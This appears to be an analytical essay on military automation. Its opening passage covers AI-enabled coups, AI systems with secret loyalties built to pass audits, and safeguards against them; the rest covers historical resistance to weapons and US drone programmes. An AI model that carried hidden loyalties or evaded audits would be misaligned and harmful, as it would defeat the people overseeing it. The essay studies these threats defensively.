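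The report proposes that developers set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has them to itself. It also proposes that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

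Buying from several suppliers is probably the most practical of these safeguards, because a plotter would then have to corrupt more than one. Audits are less reliable against a system built to pass them. Some safeguards also need the cooperation of the leaders they are meant to restrain. A president who wants soldiers loyal only to himself won't order an audit that would stop him, so legislators and courts would have to put the rules in place beforehand.

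### The new guards

The obvious objection to the whole argument is that a robot army still needs people to operate it, repair it, supply it and write its software. A ruler who dismisses his soldiers because he can't trust them must then trust these people instead.

In Bueno de Mesquita's theory, a supporter who helps to overthrow a ruler has a chance of roughly W/S of keeping a place under the next one, where W is the number of supporters a ruler needs and S is the number of people who could fill those places. When a ruler needs 10,000 riflemen and a million men could do the job, that chance is 1 per cent, and a rifleman has a lot to lose by switching sides. If the ruler instead needs 500 specialists and only 1,000 people in the country have the skills, the chance is 50 per cent. Specialists can therefore switch sides with much less risk, and the ruler has to pay each of them more to stay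 loyal.

He may still save money. If each specialist costs ten times as much as a rifleman, or $200,000 a year, the total is $100 million, half of what the riflemen cost. But each specialist can do more damage. A mutiny normally needs many soldiers to act together, while one programmer with the right access might be able to disable a fleet of drones or use it to attack the palace.

Keeping unarmed operators in a guarded building, as the commenter describes, partly answers the objection. This works better for operators, whose actions a supervisor can see on a screen, than for programmers, whose work a supervisor may not understand. If AI eventually does the programming and repairs as well, the objection becomes much weaker, but it remains strong for the weapons that armed forces can buy today. It suggests that automation changes which people a ruler depends on and may greatly reduce their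 number, but not to zero.

### Where the three views disagree

All three views allow for resistance, so an example of a general objecting to a weapon doesn't help to choose between them. They differ first about whether resistance has ever kept a weapon out of service. Those who think rivalry prevails expect delays to end when the threat becomes serious. Rosen's theory allows for delays of a generation, and under Horowitz's some forces never adopt an innovation. Only the view that rulers want obedient machines implies that a weapon the army rejects may still enter service if it is useful against the ruler's own people.

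Posen thinks that frightened civilians can force a service to change, while Builder expected the service to outlast them. But a leader who can create a new organisation doesn't have to change an old one. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will be a good test of this approach. A dictator might create a separate force solely to have one that answers to him.

If competitive pressure is decisive, governments will rewrite or ignore rules that make them lose battles. Builder's and Rosen's work suggests that a rule lasts when some group of officers gains by enforcing it. Forethought hopes developers can build rules into the machines themselves. A machine could then refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript, but only if the person giving the order cannot change its software.

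Fear of blame could slow automation or speed it up. An officer who expects to face a court if a drone kills a family may insist on approving every strike. Another may prefer to let the software choose, so that he can blame the software or its manufacturer afterwards. Which response is more common probably depends on whom courts and inquiries have punished in the past.

The last dispute is over whether leaders gain or lose control when machines replace people. A leader gains control if the machines carry out orders that pilots and soldiers were frustrating, but loses it if they make mistakes faster than he can notice, or serve someone else. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because he can't easily also use people to keep it in check. The same applies to a ruler already in power. If he doubts his machines or their programmers, he may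 keep the soldiers as well, and automation would then save him very little.

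## Whether armed forces delayed or stopped earlier weapons

Five cases often come up in arguments about military conservatism: a new way of aiming naval guns, the tank, the aircraft carrier, the intercontinental missile and the cruise missile. All five eventually entered service, but historians disagree about how long resistance delayed them and whether they were any good at the time.

Measuring a delay requires three dates: when someone showed that the weapon worked, when a force adopted it in numbers, and when it proved effective in war. A long gap between the first two doesn't prove that the force resisted the weapon, since it may have lacked money or the weapon may have needed more development.

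### Gunfire at sea

Before 1898 a gunner on a rolling warship fixed the elevation of his gun and waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target. This method was inaccurate. Morison (1950), a historian of technology, reports that in 1899 five American ships each fired at an old lightship for five minutes from about 1,600 yards and hit its sails twice in total.

Percy Scott, captain of the British cruiser *Scylla*, noticed in 1898 that one of his gunners was shooting much better than the others in rough weather. The man was turning his elevating wheel back and forth to keep the gun on the target as the ship rolled. Scott changed the gearing so that every gunner could do this, and remounted the telescopic sight so that it no longer hit the gunner in the eye when the gun recoiled. William Sims, a US Navy lieutenant, learned this "continuous-aim firing" from Scott in China in 1900 and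 sent Washington 13 reports on it over two years.

The Navy's bureaus ignored Sims's first reports. When he began sending copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance replied that the method was impossible because five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to follow a ship's roll. The bureau had run its experiment on dry land. At sea, inertia helps the gunner because the gun tends to stay still while the ship moves around it. Officials then accused Sims of falsifying evidence. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. By 1905 the method was standard in the US Navy, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. Around that time, one gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target 15 times in a minute at the same range as the 1899 test.

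Morison thought the Navy resisted because it was a society built around its weapons, so changing them threatened its members' way of life. Gunnery officers did gain power and promotions after 1903. He also concluded that a military service cannot reform itself and needs an outsider to force change.

That second conclusion is too strong. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921) reports that the Bureau of Navigation, one of the two bureaus that ignored Sims, issued an order on systematic gunnery training in September 1900, on the advice of a ship's captain. *A WWI Naval Officer's Story* (Hone, 2013) points out that Sims also had powerful friends in uniform. The admiral commanding in Asia made sure that Sims's reports reached Washington, and the head of the Bureau of Navigation saw to his appointment. Albert Niblack had held the inspector's job before Sims, and *Laying the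 Groundwork for Sims* (Blackley, 2023) calls Niblack a driving force behind the Navy's modernisation. Roosevelt took a side in an argument already under way within the Navy. The bureaus' opposition probably delayed the change by about two years, and changing the equipment and training the crews took up most of the remaining time.

### Tanks and aircraft carriers

The US Army took much longer to accept the tank as more than a helper for other troops. In 1938, 22 years after tanks first went into battle, the Army's chief of cavalry, General John Herr, warned against assuming that "the untried machine can displace the proved and tried horse". Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch (2022), in *Winged Luddites*, quote him as an example of an officer defending a way of life. They are American officers who want the Navy to buy armed drones faster, and they chose their examples to support that case.

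Congress and the infantry, as well as the cavalry, held back the US Army's tanks. In 1920 Congress abolished the Army's separate Tank Corps and gave tanks to the infantry, which wanted them to accompany soldiers on foot. When the cavalry later acquired light tanks, it called them "combat cars" to get around the law. No branch had much reason to develop tanks as a separate force. Then German armoured divisions defeated France in June 1940, and the Army set up an Armored Force within weeks. The delay was therefore closer to 20 years than to 30. Spataro and colleagues say that the Army had no separate tank force until 1950, but that is when Congress made armour a permanent branch. The Army had already raised 16 armoured divisions during the Second World War.

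Some of the 20-year delay was reasonable. Britain sent 414 tanks into battle near Amiens on 8 August 1918. The next day 145 were fit to fight, and by 12 August only six were. An officer who had seen that could sensibly doubt in 1920 that tanks would replace anything. Herr was wrong to repeat that doubt after tanks had improved. The U.S. Army also had very little money between the wars, so even an enthusiastic chief of cavalry could not have bought many tanks.

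In the usual account, "battleship admirals" held back aircraft carriers until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Spataro and colleagues repeat this account and add that the United States had carrier aviation from 1922.

Battleship officers kept the leading role for their own ships, but the interwar Navy experimented a great deal with carriers. Captain Joseph Reeves roughly tripled the number of aircraft that the first American carrier, *Langley*, could operate. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock surprise raid on the Panama Canal. In July 1940, 17 months before Pearl Harbor, Congress authorised a large programme of new carriers, along with additional battleships. Hone counts carrier aviation among the interwar Navy's successes and credits officers whom Sims had mentored. Admiral Moffett, the hero of Rosen's account, was winning his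 fight for the aviators long before the war.

Battleship officers had good reason to want aircraft, because beyond 22,000 to 26,000 yards a target's hull was below the horizon and the ship's own spotters could not see where its shells were landing. The battleship *Texas* tried using an aircraft to spot for its guns as early as February 1919, according to *Implications of the System*, an unsigned Weapons and Warfare article. These officers welcomed aircraft for spotting but were much slower to accept them as replacements for battleships.

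Battleship officers were right to be slow to adopt aircraft in the 1920s. American bombers sank a German battleship in a 1921 trial, but they flew from land and the ship was at anchor with nobody aboard. Carrier aircraft of the time could not carry a heavy enough load to sink a battleship that was moving and shooting back. If the battleship officers caused a harmful delay, it was probably a few years in the late 1930s.

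### Missiles and the bomber pilots

The two missile cases are closer to military automation because missiles took over work from bomber crews. But a person still chose the target, so neither is a case of delegation.

In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), Edmund Beard argued that the United States could have built an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) "considerably earlier" than it did. He blamed the Air Force's attachment to bombers and neglect of missiles. Some officers' writings fit his account. *White vs. LeMay*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in March 1953 General Thomas Power, deputy to the bomber commander Curtis LeMay, wrote that manned flight should have priority "at all times", whatever happened to the missile programme. Bair, an Air Force officer, found that the first push for the ICBM came from outside military channels, and gives competition with bombers for missions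 and money as one possible reason.

Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, thinks Beard was wrong. Early atomic bombs were so heavy that a missile able to carry one between continents would have been enormous. They were also so weak that the missile would have had to land closer to its target than 1940s guidance systems allowed. In November 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, and scientists soon predicted light versions hundreds of times as powerful as the early bombs, which meant a missile could be smaller and less accurate. The Air Force approved Atlas, the first American ICBM, in March 1954, only 16 months after the test. Atlas flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959.

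The Soviet Union provides a useful check on this argument because it gave its ballistic missiles to the army's artillery, which had no bomber pilots to protect. If pilots had been the main obstacle in the United States, the Soviets should have moved much sooner. But like the United States, they approved an ICBM in 1954, flew it in 1957 and deployed it in 1959. Beard believed that the Soviets had started in 1946 and won the race. Many Americans believed the same after a Soviet missile launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. The Soviets began their missile without knowing that light thermonuclear bombs were possible, and designed a bigger rocket instead. This fits Gainor's account less well, because it shows that a country willing to build a bigger rocket did not have to wait for a light bomb.

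Gainor may also be too quick to treat immaturity and resistance as separate explanations, because a missile's maturity depends partly on how much is spent on it. The Air Force's early test rocket, the MX-774, lost its contract in the budget cuts of 1947. Kenneth Werrell, a former Air Force historian whom Gainor quotes, calls this a "Catch-22" because the missile couldn't get money until it had shown what it could do, which took money. Donald MacKenzie, who wrote a history of missile guidance, suggests that a preference for bombers may have led the Air Force to demand more accuracy than an ICBM needed. Like the Navy's experiment on dry land, such a demand makes resistance look like an engineering judgment. Gainor's claim that the Air Force followed expert advice is also weaker than it sounds, since he accepts that the Air Force had chosen the experts and strongly influenced them.

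Open resistance to the ICBM achieved little after 1954. In May of that year General Thomas White, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, made the missile the service's top priority over LeMay's heated objection. Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, and General Bernard Schriever pushed the programme forward. LeMay dropped his opposition in 1958, when the Air Force began work on Minuteman, a much better missile. Foreign rivalry affected the timing less than one might expect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program* attributes the acceleration to the thermonuclear breakthrough and expressly denies that intelligence data prompted it.

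Before 1953 the Air Force preferred winged missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, to ballistic ones. The historian John Lonnquest, whose work Gainor discusses, thinks it liked them partly because they resembled aeroplanes. A wingless missile also looked like an artillery shell, which would have helped the Army's claim to control it. The Air Force's preference redirected missile development, but service culture may not fully explain it. Analysts at RAND, who had no pilots' jobs to protect, also recommended winged missiles until the end of the 1940s.

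Werrell's 1985 history, *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, follows these winged weapons, now called cruise missiles, from the First World War onwards. Germany fired thousands of V-1s in 1944 and 1945, and the United States built a close copy. In the 1950s American forces deployed several more, including Snark, which could fly between continents. Snark was in service only from 1959 to 1961, and one launched from Florida in 1956 went off course and came down in Brazil. By then the Air Force had practical reasons to prefer ballistic missiles, whether or not it was also prejudiced against cruise missiles.

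By the early 1970s, small engines and better guidance had made an accurate cruise missile possible. The Air Force wanted one mainly as a decoy to help its bombers get past Soviet defences. It resisted a long-range armed version, which might have made its planned B-1 bomber look unnecessary. In *Cruise Missiles*, edited by Richard Betts in 1981, Robert Art and Stephen Ockenden describe how civilians pushed the weapon onto reluctant services. Henry Kissinger wanted it as a bargaining chip in arms talks, and senior civilians in the Pentagon kept the programme going. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, which left the Air Force relying on old bombers that needed the missile. The missile entered service in 1982, after President Reagan had revived the B-1.

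### How long the delays lasted

The dates below are for the United States except where stated. The last column gives the effect of resistance alone, excluding as far as possible any time lost to immature machines or lack of money.

| Weapon | Shown to work | Adopted in numbers | Proven in war | Main resisters | What ended the resistance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-aim gunfire | 1898 (Britain) | By 1905 | No clear test | Bureau of Ordnance | Roosevelt and Sims's allies in the Navy | Delay of about 2 years |
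| Tank as a separate force | 1916–18 (Britain and France) | 1940–42 | 1940 (Germany) | Infantry and cavalry | The fall of France | Narrowing, and delay of up to 20 years |
| Aircraft carrier as main striking force | 1929, in exercises | 1942–43 | 1941–42 | Battleship officers | Naval aviators, then Pearl Harbor | Narrowing, and delay of perhaps a few years |
| ICBM | 1957 | Early 1960s | Never used in war | Bomber generals | Thermonuclear bomb, Gardner, Schriever and White | Some redirection; length of delay disputed |
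| Accurate cruise missile | Late 1970s | From 1982 | 1991 | Bomber and carrier aviators | Pentagon civilians, Kissinger and Carter | Narrowing, and delay of a few years |

Armed forces did not prevent the weapon's adoption in any of the five cases. They commonly narrowed its use instead, because officers could often find a use for the new machine that left their own role alone. The longest delay came when the Army had little money and no dangerous enemy nearby, and it ended within weeks of a shock abroad. That fits the view that rivalry eventually overrides resistance. The gunnery and cruise missile cases fit it less well, because political leaders and reformers overcame the resistance without any defeat to prompt them.

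These five cases are also not fully independent evidence. Beard and Robert Perry, an Air Force historian who had criticised the missile programme earlier, both drew on Morison's essay about gunnery. Perry compared the Air Force of the early 1950s to Sims's opponents. Once historians had a story about stubborn officers, they were more likely to interpret the next case the same way.

### Weapons that left few traces

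A more serious problem is that these cases became famous because the weapon succeeded. In each, the weapon later proved its worth, which showed that its advocate was right and its opponents were wrong. If the opponents had stopped it, there would usually have been no later success to prove them wrong, and probably nobody would have written a book about the case.

The gunnery case nearly disappeared in this way. In 1892, six years before Scott's discovery, an American officer named Bradley Fiske put a telescopic sight on a warship and outlined the possibility of continuous-aim firing. His commanding officer condemned the sight as useless, and Fiske turned to designing a range finder. If Scott had not happened to watch one unusual gunner, few people would know that the US Navy had passed up the idea. Counting from 1892, the delay before Sims's appointment was ten years rather than two.

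If officers resisted twenty useful weapons and stopped ten of them for good, historians could easily write about only the ten that were adopted, and their readers would conclude that resistance never works. Gainor's list of American missiles includes Triton, a long-range missile that the Navy proposed but never built. The list gives Triton only one line, which is too little to tell whether it was a bad idea or a good one that lacked a patron.

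The same selection makes resisters look more foolish than they were, because opposition to weapons that failed is seldom told as a lesson about military culture. Gainor mentions that the Air Force also studied nuclear propulsion for its missiles and aircraft, work that produced no usable system. A general who had opposed it from the start would have been right.

Comparing countries helps a little with this problem. If one navy blocked a useful weapon, a rival would probably adopt it eventually, and historians would notice the difference. It is hard to think of a major weapon that one great power's officers permanently blocked while its rivals used it successfully. But this check fails if officers everywhere have the same interests. If pilots run every large air force, for example, they might all hold back the same uncrewed aircraft.

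The history is therefore good evidence that a service can delay a weapon by several years, and occasionally by a couple of decades. There is very little evidence that a service can permanently stop a weapon that works and that a rival has. A fair test would be to track what happened to every weapon that passed its trials in a given period, including little-known ones.

### Thirty years without missile defences

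Service culture played little part in one of the longest periods of restraint, which concerned missile defence. In the 1960s and 1970s the US Army developed its Nike anti-aircraft missiles into a defence against Soviet ICBMs. The Army wanted the system, and no powerful group of officers stood to lose its role. But budgets shrank, and many experts doubted that the interceptors would work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one.

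The treaty lasted 30 years, longer than any delay in the table. It directly reduced competitive pressure because each country knew the other had accepted the same limit, and satellites could spot the large radars a nationwide defence would need. Doubts about the technology also made the limit easier to accept, since neither side was giving up a weapon it could count on.

The United States continued to research missile defence while it held back from deploying it. President Reagan began a huge programme in 1983, and by 1999 the country had spent about $60 billion on missile defence, according to an estimate cited by Gainor. Political support for missile defence outlasted the Soviet Union. After giving six months' notice, President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and two years later American crews began installing interceptors in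 silos in Alaska.

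## Pilots and uncrewed combat aircraft in the US Air Force and Navy

Between 1991 and 2015 the US Air Force bought hundreds of drones that crews flew from the ground, most of them useful only where the enemy had weak air defences. The Air Force and the Navy also flew stealthy prototypes meant for attacking well-defended targets, but neither bought such an aircraft. Many officers and some members of Congress blame the pilots who run both services. Their argument is strong on how the Air Force treated its drone crews but weaker on the cancelled aircraft, because cost, unclear missions and vulnerable radio links also counted against those projects.

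### The Predator and Robert Gates

The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that can watch one place for most of a day. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it by satellite link, often from Nevada. The Predator began as an Army technology project, flew over Bosnia in 1995, and then passed to the Air Force. Sam Vincent (2019), in *Innovation, technology and security*, describes American drones as marginal throughout the Cold War despite repeated efforts to develop them. The hunt for terrorists, especially after September 2001, provided a mission that suited the Predator.

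Fighter pilots were among its early supporters. *Culture and Drones*, a commentary in Inside Unmanned Systems by an early user of the aircraft, credits General John Jumper with the foresight to order missiles for it. The armed version reached the Middle East a few days after the 11 September attacks.

Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in December 2006, thought the Air Force was far too slow to send drones to Iraq and Afghanistan. In 1992, when he ran the CIA, he had asked it to help develop advanced drones, and it had refused. He was told this was because people joined the Air Force to fly aeroplanes, and drones had no pilot. *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) reconstructs the later dispute from Gates's memoir and interviews with officers. In 2007 the Air Force ran eight Predator patrols, each with about 80 people. Gates demanded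 18 within a year and later 60. He added $2 billion to the Air Force's budget and visited bases in Nevada, Iraq and Afghanistan, where he thought he saw unused capacity.

In 2008 Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. The official reason was careless handling of nuclear weapons, but Grant, an Air Force officer, links the dismissals to the dispute over drones. The drone fleet then grew quickly.

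The Air Force had some good reasons to hesitate. Its planners didn't know how long the wars would last, or whether 60 patrols would be useful afterwards. Many officers considered the Predator a "one trick pony" that could survive only in undefended skies. Later events support their view. Iran shot down a large Navy surveillance drone in 2019, and in spring 2025 Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers, the Predator's bigger successor, in about six weeks. Gates wanted to win the wars the country was fighting, while the Air Force was also preparing for a war against a much stronger enemy.

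The pilots' culture shows more clearly in how the Air Force flew its drones than in how many it bought. *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre 2014) compared the Predator with the Army's Gray Eagle, an almost identical aircraft. Air Force officers in flight suits flew the Predator with a joystick from a mock cockpit. One officer told Grant that drone crews paid small fines if they called the control station anything but a cockpit. The Army let enlisted soldiers direct the Gray Eagle from a console, and software handled take-off and landing.

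In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million towards better controls that would let one person fly several drones at once. Four years later, Paul Scharre reported, the Air Force had not complied. Some in the service regarded such aircraft as "out of control", and officials privately said the technology could wait until the "decade after next". Meanwhile, the Army was about to give each operator two aircraft.

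Scharre was not a neutral observer, because he had worked on policy for uncrewed systems in the defense secretary's office. But money and technology can't easily explain the difference, because the two aircraft were nearly the same. Early attempts to control several drones at once had frustrated their operators, but that was a reason to improve the controls rather than leave them as they were. One person can fly several aircraft only if software does more of the flying. So the Air Force was buying many uncrewed aircraft while resisting handing over to software the work that defined a pilot.

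The Army refused to let soldiers fly drones from the United States between deployments, though this would have let it cover more ground cheaply. Scharre attributes this taboo to a belief that soldiers should go to war in person and to a fear that the Air Force would take over the Army's aircraft.

### Promotions for remote pilots

Drone crews competed poorly for senior jobs. Spinetta (2013), in *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, quotes figures that two senators sent to congressional auditors in 2012. Over five years, the share of drone officers promoted to major fell from 96 to 78 per cent, while the share in other career fields was between 91 and 96 per cent.

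Drone pilots' low promotion rates partly reflect which pilots other squadrons had been willing to give up, and prejudice on the promotion boards may not be the main reason. The Air Force first staffed its drone squadrons with pilots who had failed medical tests and others who didn't want to be there, many of them weak performers in their old units. In 2008 its new chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, admitted that the service's personnel policies had turned the drone force into a "leper colony".

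Rules on command were a more lasting obstacle. Spinetta found that a pilot normally had to command a wing, a unit of several squadrons, to become a general. Drone pilots had one wing to command, while fighter pilots had 26. The drone wing had eight squadrons, compared with two or three in a typical fighter wing.

Fighter pilots kept wing commands even as the fighter force shrank. In 1964 the Air Force had 79 fighter squadrons in 21 wings. By 2013 it had 54 fighter squadrons, which would have made about 14 wings at the 1964 ratio, but fighter pilots commanded 26. Hours flying drones also didn't count towards the recent flying experience required for wing command, so officers who had spent their whole careers on drones could not compete.

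This did little immediate harm to the drone pilots it would have excluded, because the Air Force created a separate career field for them only in October 2010, and pilots normally command a wing about 20 years into their careers. But a young officer could see that a career flying drones would not lead to wing command.

Political pressure helped open the path to promotion for drone officers. In June 2011 Gates ordered the Air Force to give them a better chance of reaching senior posts, and Congress later demanded a plan to raise their promotion rates. Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at RAND, notes that the Air Force began choosing more bases for drone units in 2016, which could give drone pilots more wings to command. She also cites a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that their promotion rates had increased. If Rosen is right that innovation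 depends on who becomes a general, the full effect will come only in the 2030s, when the officers who joined the new career field in 2010 become eligible for that rank.

### The joint programme

A drone that could replace a fighter or bomber threatened pilots more directly than the Predator did. In 1999 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began work on Boeing's X-45, a stealthy aircraft meant to destroy air defences. DARPA also proposed a naval version, which led to Northrop Grumman's X-47. In tests the X-45 found and attacked simulated missile sites, and two X-45s could coordinate their actions while a person supervised.

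In 2003 the Pentagon merged the projects into the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System, or J-UCAS. The Air Force wanted an aircraft to attack air defences, while the Navy wanted one that could fly armed surveillance from a carrier. Grant found that combining these requirements made the aircraft bigger and more expensive. Congress cut funding because it thought the programme had not coordinated properly with the services. Even Jumper, who had armed the Predator and was by then Air Force chief of staff, complained in 2005 that the X-45 had to get beyond being "a novelty".

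In its 2006 strategy review, the Pentagon ended J-UCAS and told the Air Force to start work on a new bomber and the Navy to develop a long-range carrier drone. Spataro and colleagues quote a Boeing employee who said the company heard that its aircraft was "expected to be too good" and might have hurt sales of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. This is weak evidence, because the employee is anonymous and Boeing had lost the work. The motive is believable, since the Pentagon was committing to the F-35 at about that time, but Grant's evidence suggests that both services were also glad to escape a shared design.

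The Air Force got the crewed B-21. J-UCAS may therefore be a case of redirection, in which money moved from an uncrewed attack aircraft to a crewed one. But the B-21 was also a much larger aircraft with a clearer mission.

### From a carrier landing to a tanker

The Navy continued alone and in 2007 hired Northrop Grumman to build two demonstrators, the X-47Bs. In July 2013 one landed by itself on the carrier *George H.W. Bush*. X-47Bs later took turns with crewed aircraft in the landing pattern, and in April 2015 one refuelled in flight. The Navy put both into storage that summer, having spent more than $1.4 billion. They had shown that an uncrewed aircraft could operate from a carrier, which many people had doubted, but not that it could survive enemy defences. The first one flew without its stealth coating and some of its mission equipment.

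The Navy meant to follow them with a combat aircraft called UCLASS (Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike). The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) describes how the aircraft's requirements became less demanding over time. *Innovation Lost* (Turner and Wickert, 2016) traces the process up to the aircraft's cancellation. The table below refers several times to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers who approve the services' statements of what they need.

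| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | The council, at the Navy's request | Approved an aircraft to watch and strike targets in defended airspace |
| 2012 | The council, at the Navy's request | Cut the payload from about 6,000 to 1,000 pounds and limited the aircraft to undefended airspace |
| April 2013 | Admiral Jonathan Greenert, head of the Navy | Signed the detailed requirement for the weaker aircraft |
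| 2014 | The council, partly after criticism from Congress | Reopened the requirement, and the Navy delayed its request for bids |
| Late 2015 | Congress | More than doubled the money the Navy had asked for, and told it to build an aircraft for defended airspace |
| February 2016 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Ended UCLASS and substituted an uncrewed tanker |

The camps did not split cleanly between pilots and non-pilots. Grant lists Admiral James Winnefeld, a former fighter pilot who chaired the council, among those who wanted the lighter aircraft, along with the Navy's civilian head of acquisition and the staff offices for aviation and intelligence. Senator John McCain, Representative Randy Forbes, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus and Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wanted the stealthy strike aircraft. Grant puts Greenert in this second group, even though Greenert had signed the weaker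 requirement.

The lighter aircraft would have been useful during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, when Air Force Predators flew ten-hour round trips from land bases. A drone from a carrier could have arrived within minutes. The Navy also wanted UCLASS to stay airborne for at least 14 hours without refuelling, so that it could keep watch while the carrier's deck was closed. Robert Martinage, a former Navy under secretary, argued that such endurance came at the expense of stealth and weapons, and that the Navy could not add these later.

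Cost had the same effect. The Navy reportedly set a limit of $150 million for enough aircraft to keep one constantly on watch. Turner and Wickert estimate that this would take two aircraft, or $75 million each, while equally stealthy crewed fighters cost substantially more.

### Whether the pilots were to blame

Turner and Wickert rule out immature technology and lack of money, and conclude that bureaucratic resistance killed UCLASS. They dismiss the first explanation too quickly, since the X-47B had proved only part of the technology, but their evidence on money is stronger. Congress offered the Navy more than it had requested for UCLASS, and also paid to continue the X-47B when the Navy had explicitly said it didn't want the money. The budget that ended UCLASS also funded more Super Hornets, the Navy's main carrier fighter, and faster purchases of the F-35, so the Pentagon could afford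 aircraft but preferred crewed ones.

But an admiral could reasonably have refused the money, because Congress was offering it for a year and the Navy would have had to run an expensive programme for decades. Each new type of aircraft on a carrier also needs its own spare parts and mechanics, and space on board is very limited.

The absence of a dangerous enemy explains the early years fairly well. In Grant's view, the Navy's drone began without a clear mission because American planners saw no air defences that could stop their existing aircraft. But the absence of such an enemy can't explain why the requirements for UCLASS were scaled back. In its 2012 strategic guidance, the Pentagon promised whatever investment was needed to operate against enemies with strong defences, yet that same year the Navy asked for a drone that would stay away from such enemies.

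The best technical objection to uncrewed combat aircraft is that their data links may fail. An enemy able to shoot down aircraft can probably also jam radio signals, and Grant found that keeping a person connected to the aircraft was a problem in every type he studied. Spataro and colleagues reply that, according to some studies, autonomous aircraft remain effective with up to 90 per cent of their communications lost. This works only if the aircraft may act without human approval. A drone sent to bomb a bridge needs a link no more than a cruise missile does, but one searching for mobile missile launchers must either get a person's approval to strike or select the target autonomously. The data-link objection therefore depends partly on a prior judgement that a machine should not choose the target.

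Direct evidence of the pilots' motives is thin. Captain Edward McCabe, a naval aviator, told Grant that his community fought the X-47 and UCLASS until they went away. Another captain explained that the Navy grades every carrier landing and that pilots take great pride in their grades. An aircraft that lands itself makes this skill look less special.

But Michael Wallace, who had commanded a carrier's air wing, disagreed. He thought pilots found the technology exciting and would have welcomed a drone that took on the most dangerous targets, but had never heard a convincing account of what the technology was for. Grant found many of his naval interviewees at the school where he was studying, so his few interviews can't establish what thousands of aviators thought.

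Grant cites a 2014 USNI News report that the Navy had changed the UCLASS requirement to preserve its next-generation fighter. A stealthy drone that could bomb defended targets would have made a new crewed fighter harder to justify to Congress, while a surveillance drone or a tanker would not.

Grant compared ten Air Force and Navy programmes and concluded that the services adopted a drone mainly when it solved a recognised military problem and had steady funding, while culture strengthened or weakened adoption. However, he found that culture had a significant effect on the UCLASS programme. The two findings are compatible if culture matters most when the need for an aircraft is unclear. His method may still understate culture's effect, because officers who dislike an aircraft also help decide whether it is needed. Lee gives culture a larger role and thinks competing norms within the Air Force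 explain its halting development of the Predator.

Cost and real demand for a surveillance drone probably led to the first cuts to UCLASS, while protecting crewed fighters probably mattered more in the final choice of a tanker. Posen's theory fits this case badly. Members of Congress saw a growing foreign threat and intervened with money and orders, but they lost because other civilians, in the Pentagon, disagreed.

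### Who welcomed drones

Other parts of the Navy readily adopted drones. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, surface sailors aboard the battleship *Iowa* were the first Americans to use the Pioneer, an Israeli-designed reconnaissance drone, in 1986. They later adopted uncrewed helicopters and small ScanEagle drones. In the Army and Air Force, intelligence officers were the leading supporters of drones. The commentary was written by a former adviser to Boeing on its UCLASS design, who clearly regretted the tanker but says that aviators' most rational objection to drones is usually safety.

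Surface officers also had their own reasons to support drones. A drone lets a destroyer's captain see beyond the horizon without requesting an aircraft from a carrier, and it takes nobody's job on the ship. The same officers might have been less enthusiastic about automation that replaced the captain.

Their interest in drones went back further than the *Iowa*. From 1963, destroyers carried the QH-50, a small uncrewed helicopter that was armed with torpedoes and controlled by sailors on the ship. The Navy built 786 of them and dropped the programme by 1971. Grant reports concern at the time that the QH-50 competed with a new crewed helicopter. The Navy had also lost about half of its QH-50s, which was a good reason to replace them.

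*The Hand Behind Unmanned*, by the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, argues that beliefs partly explain which uncrewed systems the United States bought and how many. Some officials believed that technology was revolutionising war, and others that the public would not accept many American deaths. The services also had their own ideas of who they were. The Predator fits this account well, since it reduced the danger to American crews but was still flown by a pilot with a joystick, from a control station called a cockpit. In earlier research, Schneider and Macdonald found that many ground troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones.

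### Wingmen

The Air Force now wants uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside its crewed ones. In 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics, which makes the Predator, to develop the first two designs, and both flew in 2025. The first models are meant to carry air-to-air missiles. In 2023 the Air Force based its planning on about 1,000 of these aircraft, two for each of 500 crewed fighters.

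The Navy is also keeping a crewed fighter, the F/A-XX, at the centre of its plans as the intended successor to the Super Hornet. Turner and Wickert quote the Navy's director of air warfare, who in 2016 imagined a single pilot leading three drones and controlling a front 100 miles wide, which would make that pilot more important than any fighter pilot today.

The MQ-25 Stingray, the tanker that replaced UCLASS, has been slow to arrive. Boeing won the contract in 2018. In early 2022 Spataro and colleagues reported that the Navy expected the aircraft to be ready for first use in 2025, but the first production-standard one had not flown by the end of that year. Spataro and colleagues blame the Navy's deliberate caution for the slow progress of carrier drones. Pilots have little reason to obstruct the MQ-25, because it extends the range of their fighters and spares Super Hornets from refuelling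 duty. Its delays suggest that a stealthy strike drone would have taken many years even with the pilots' full support.

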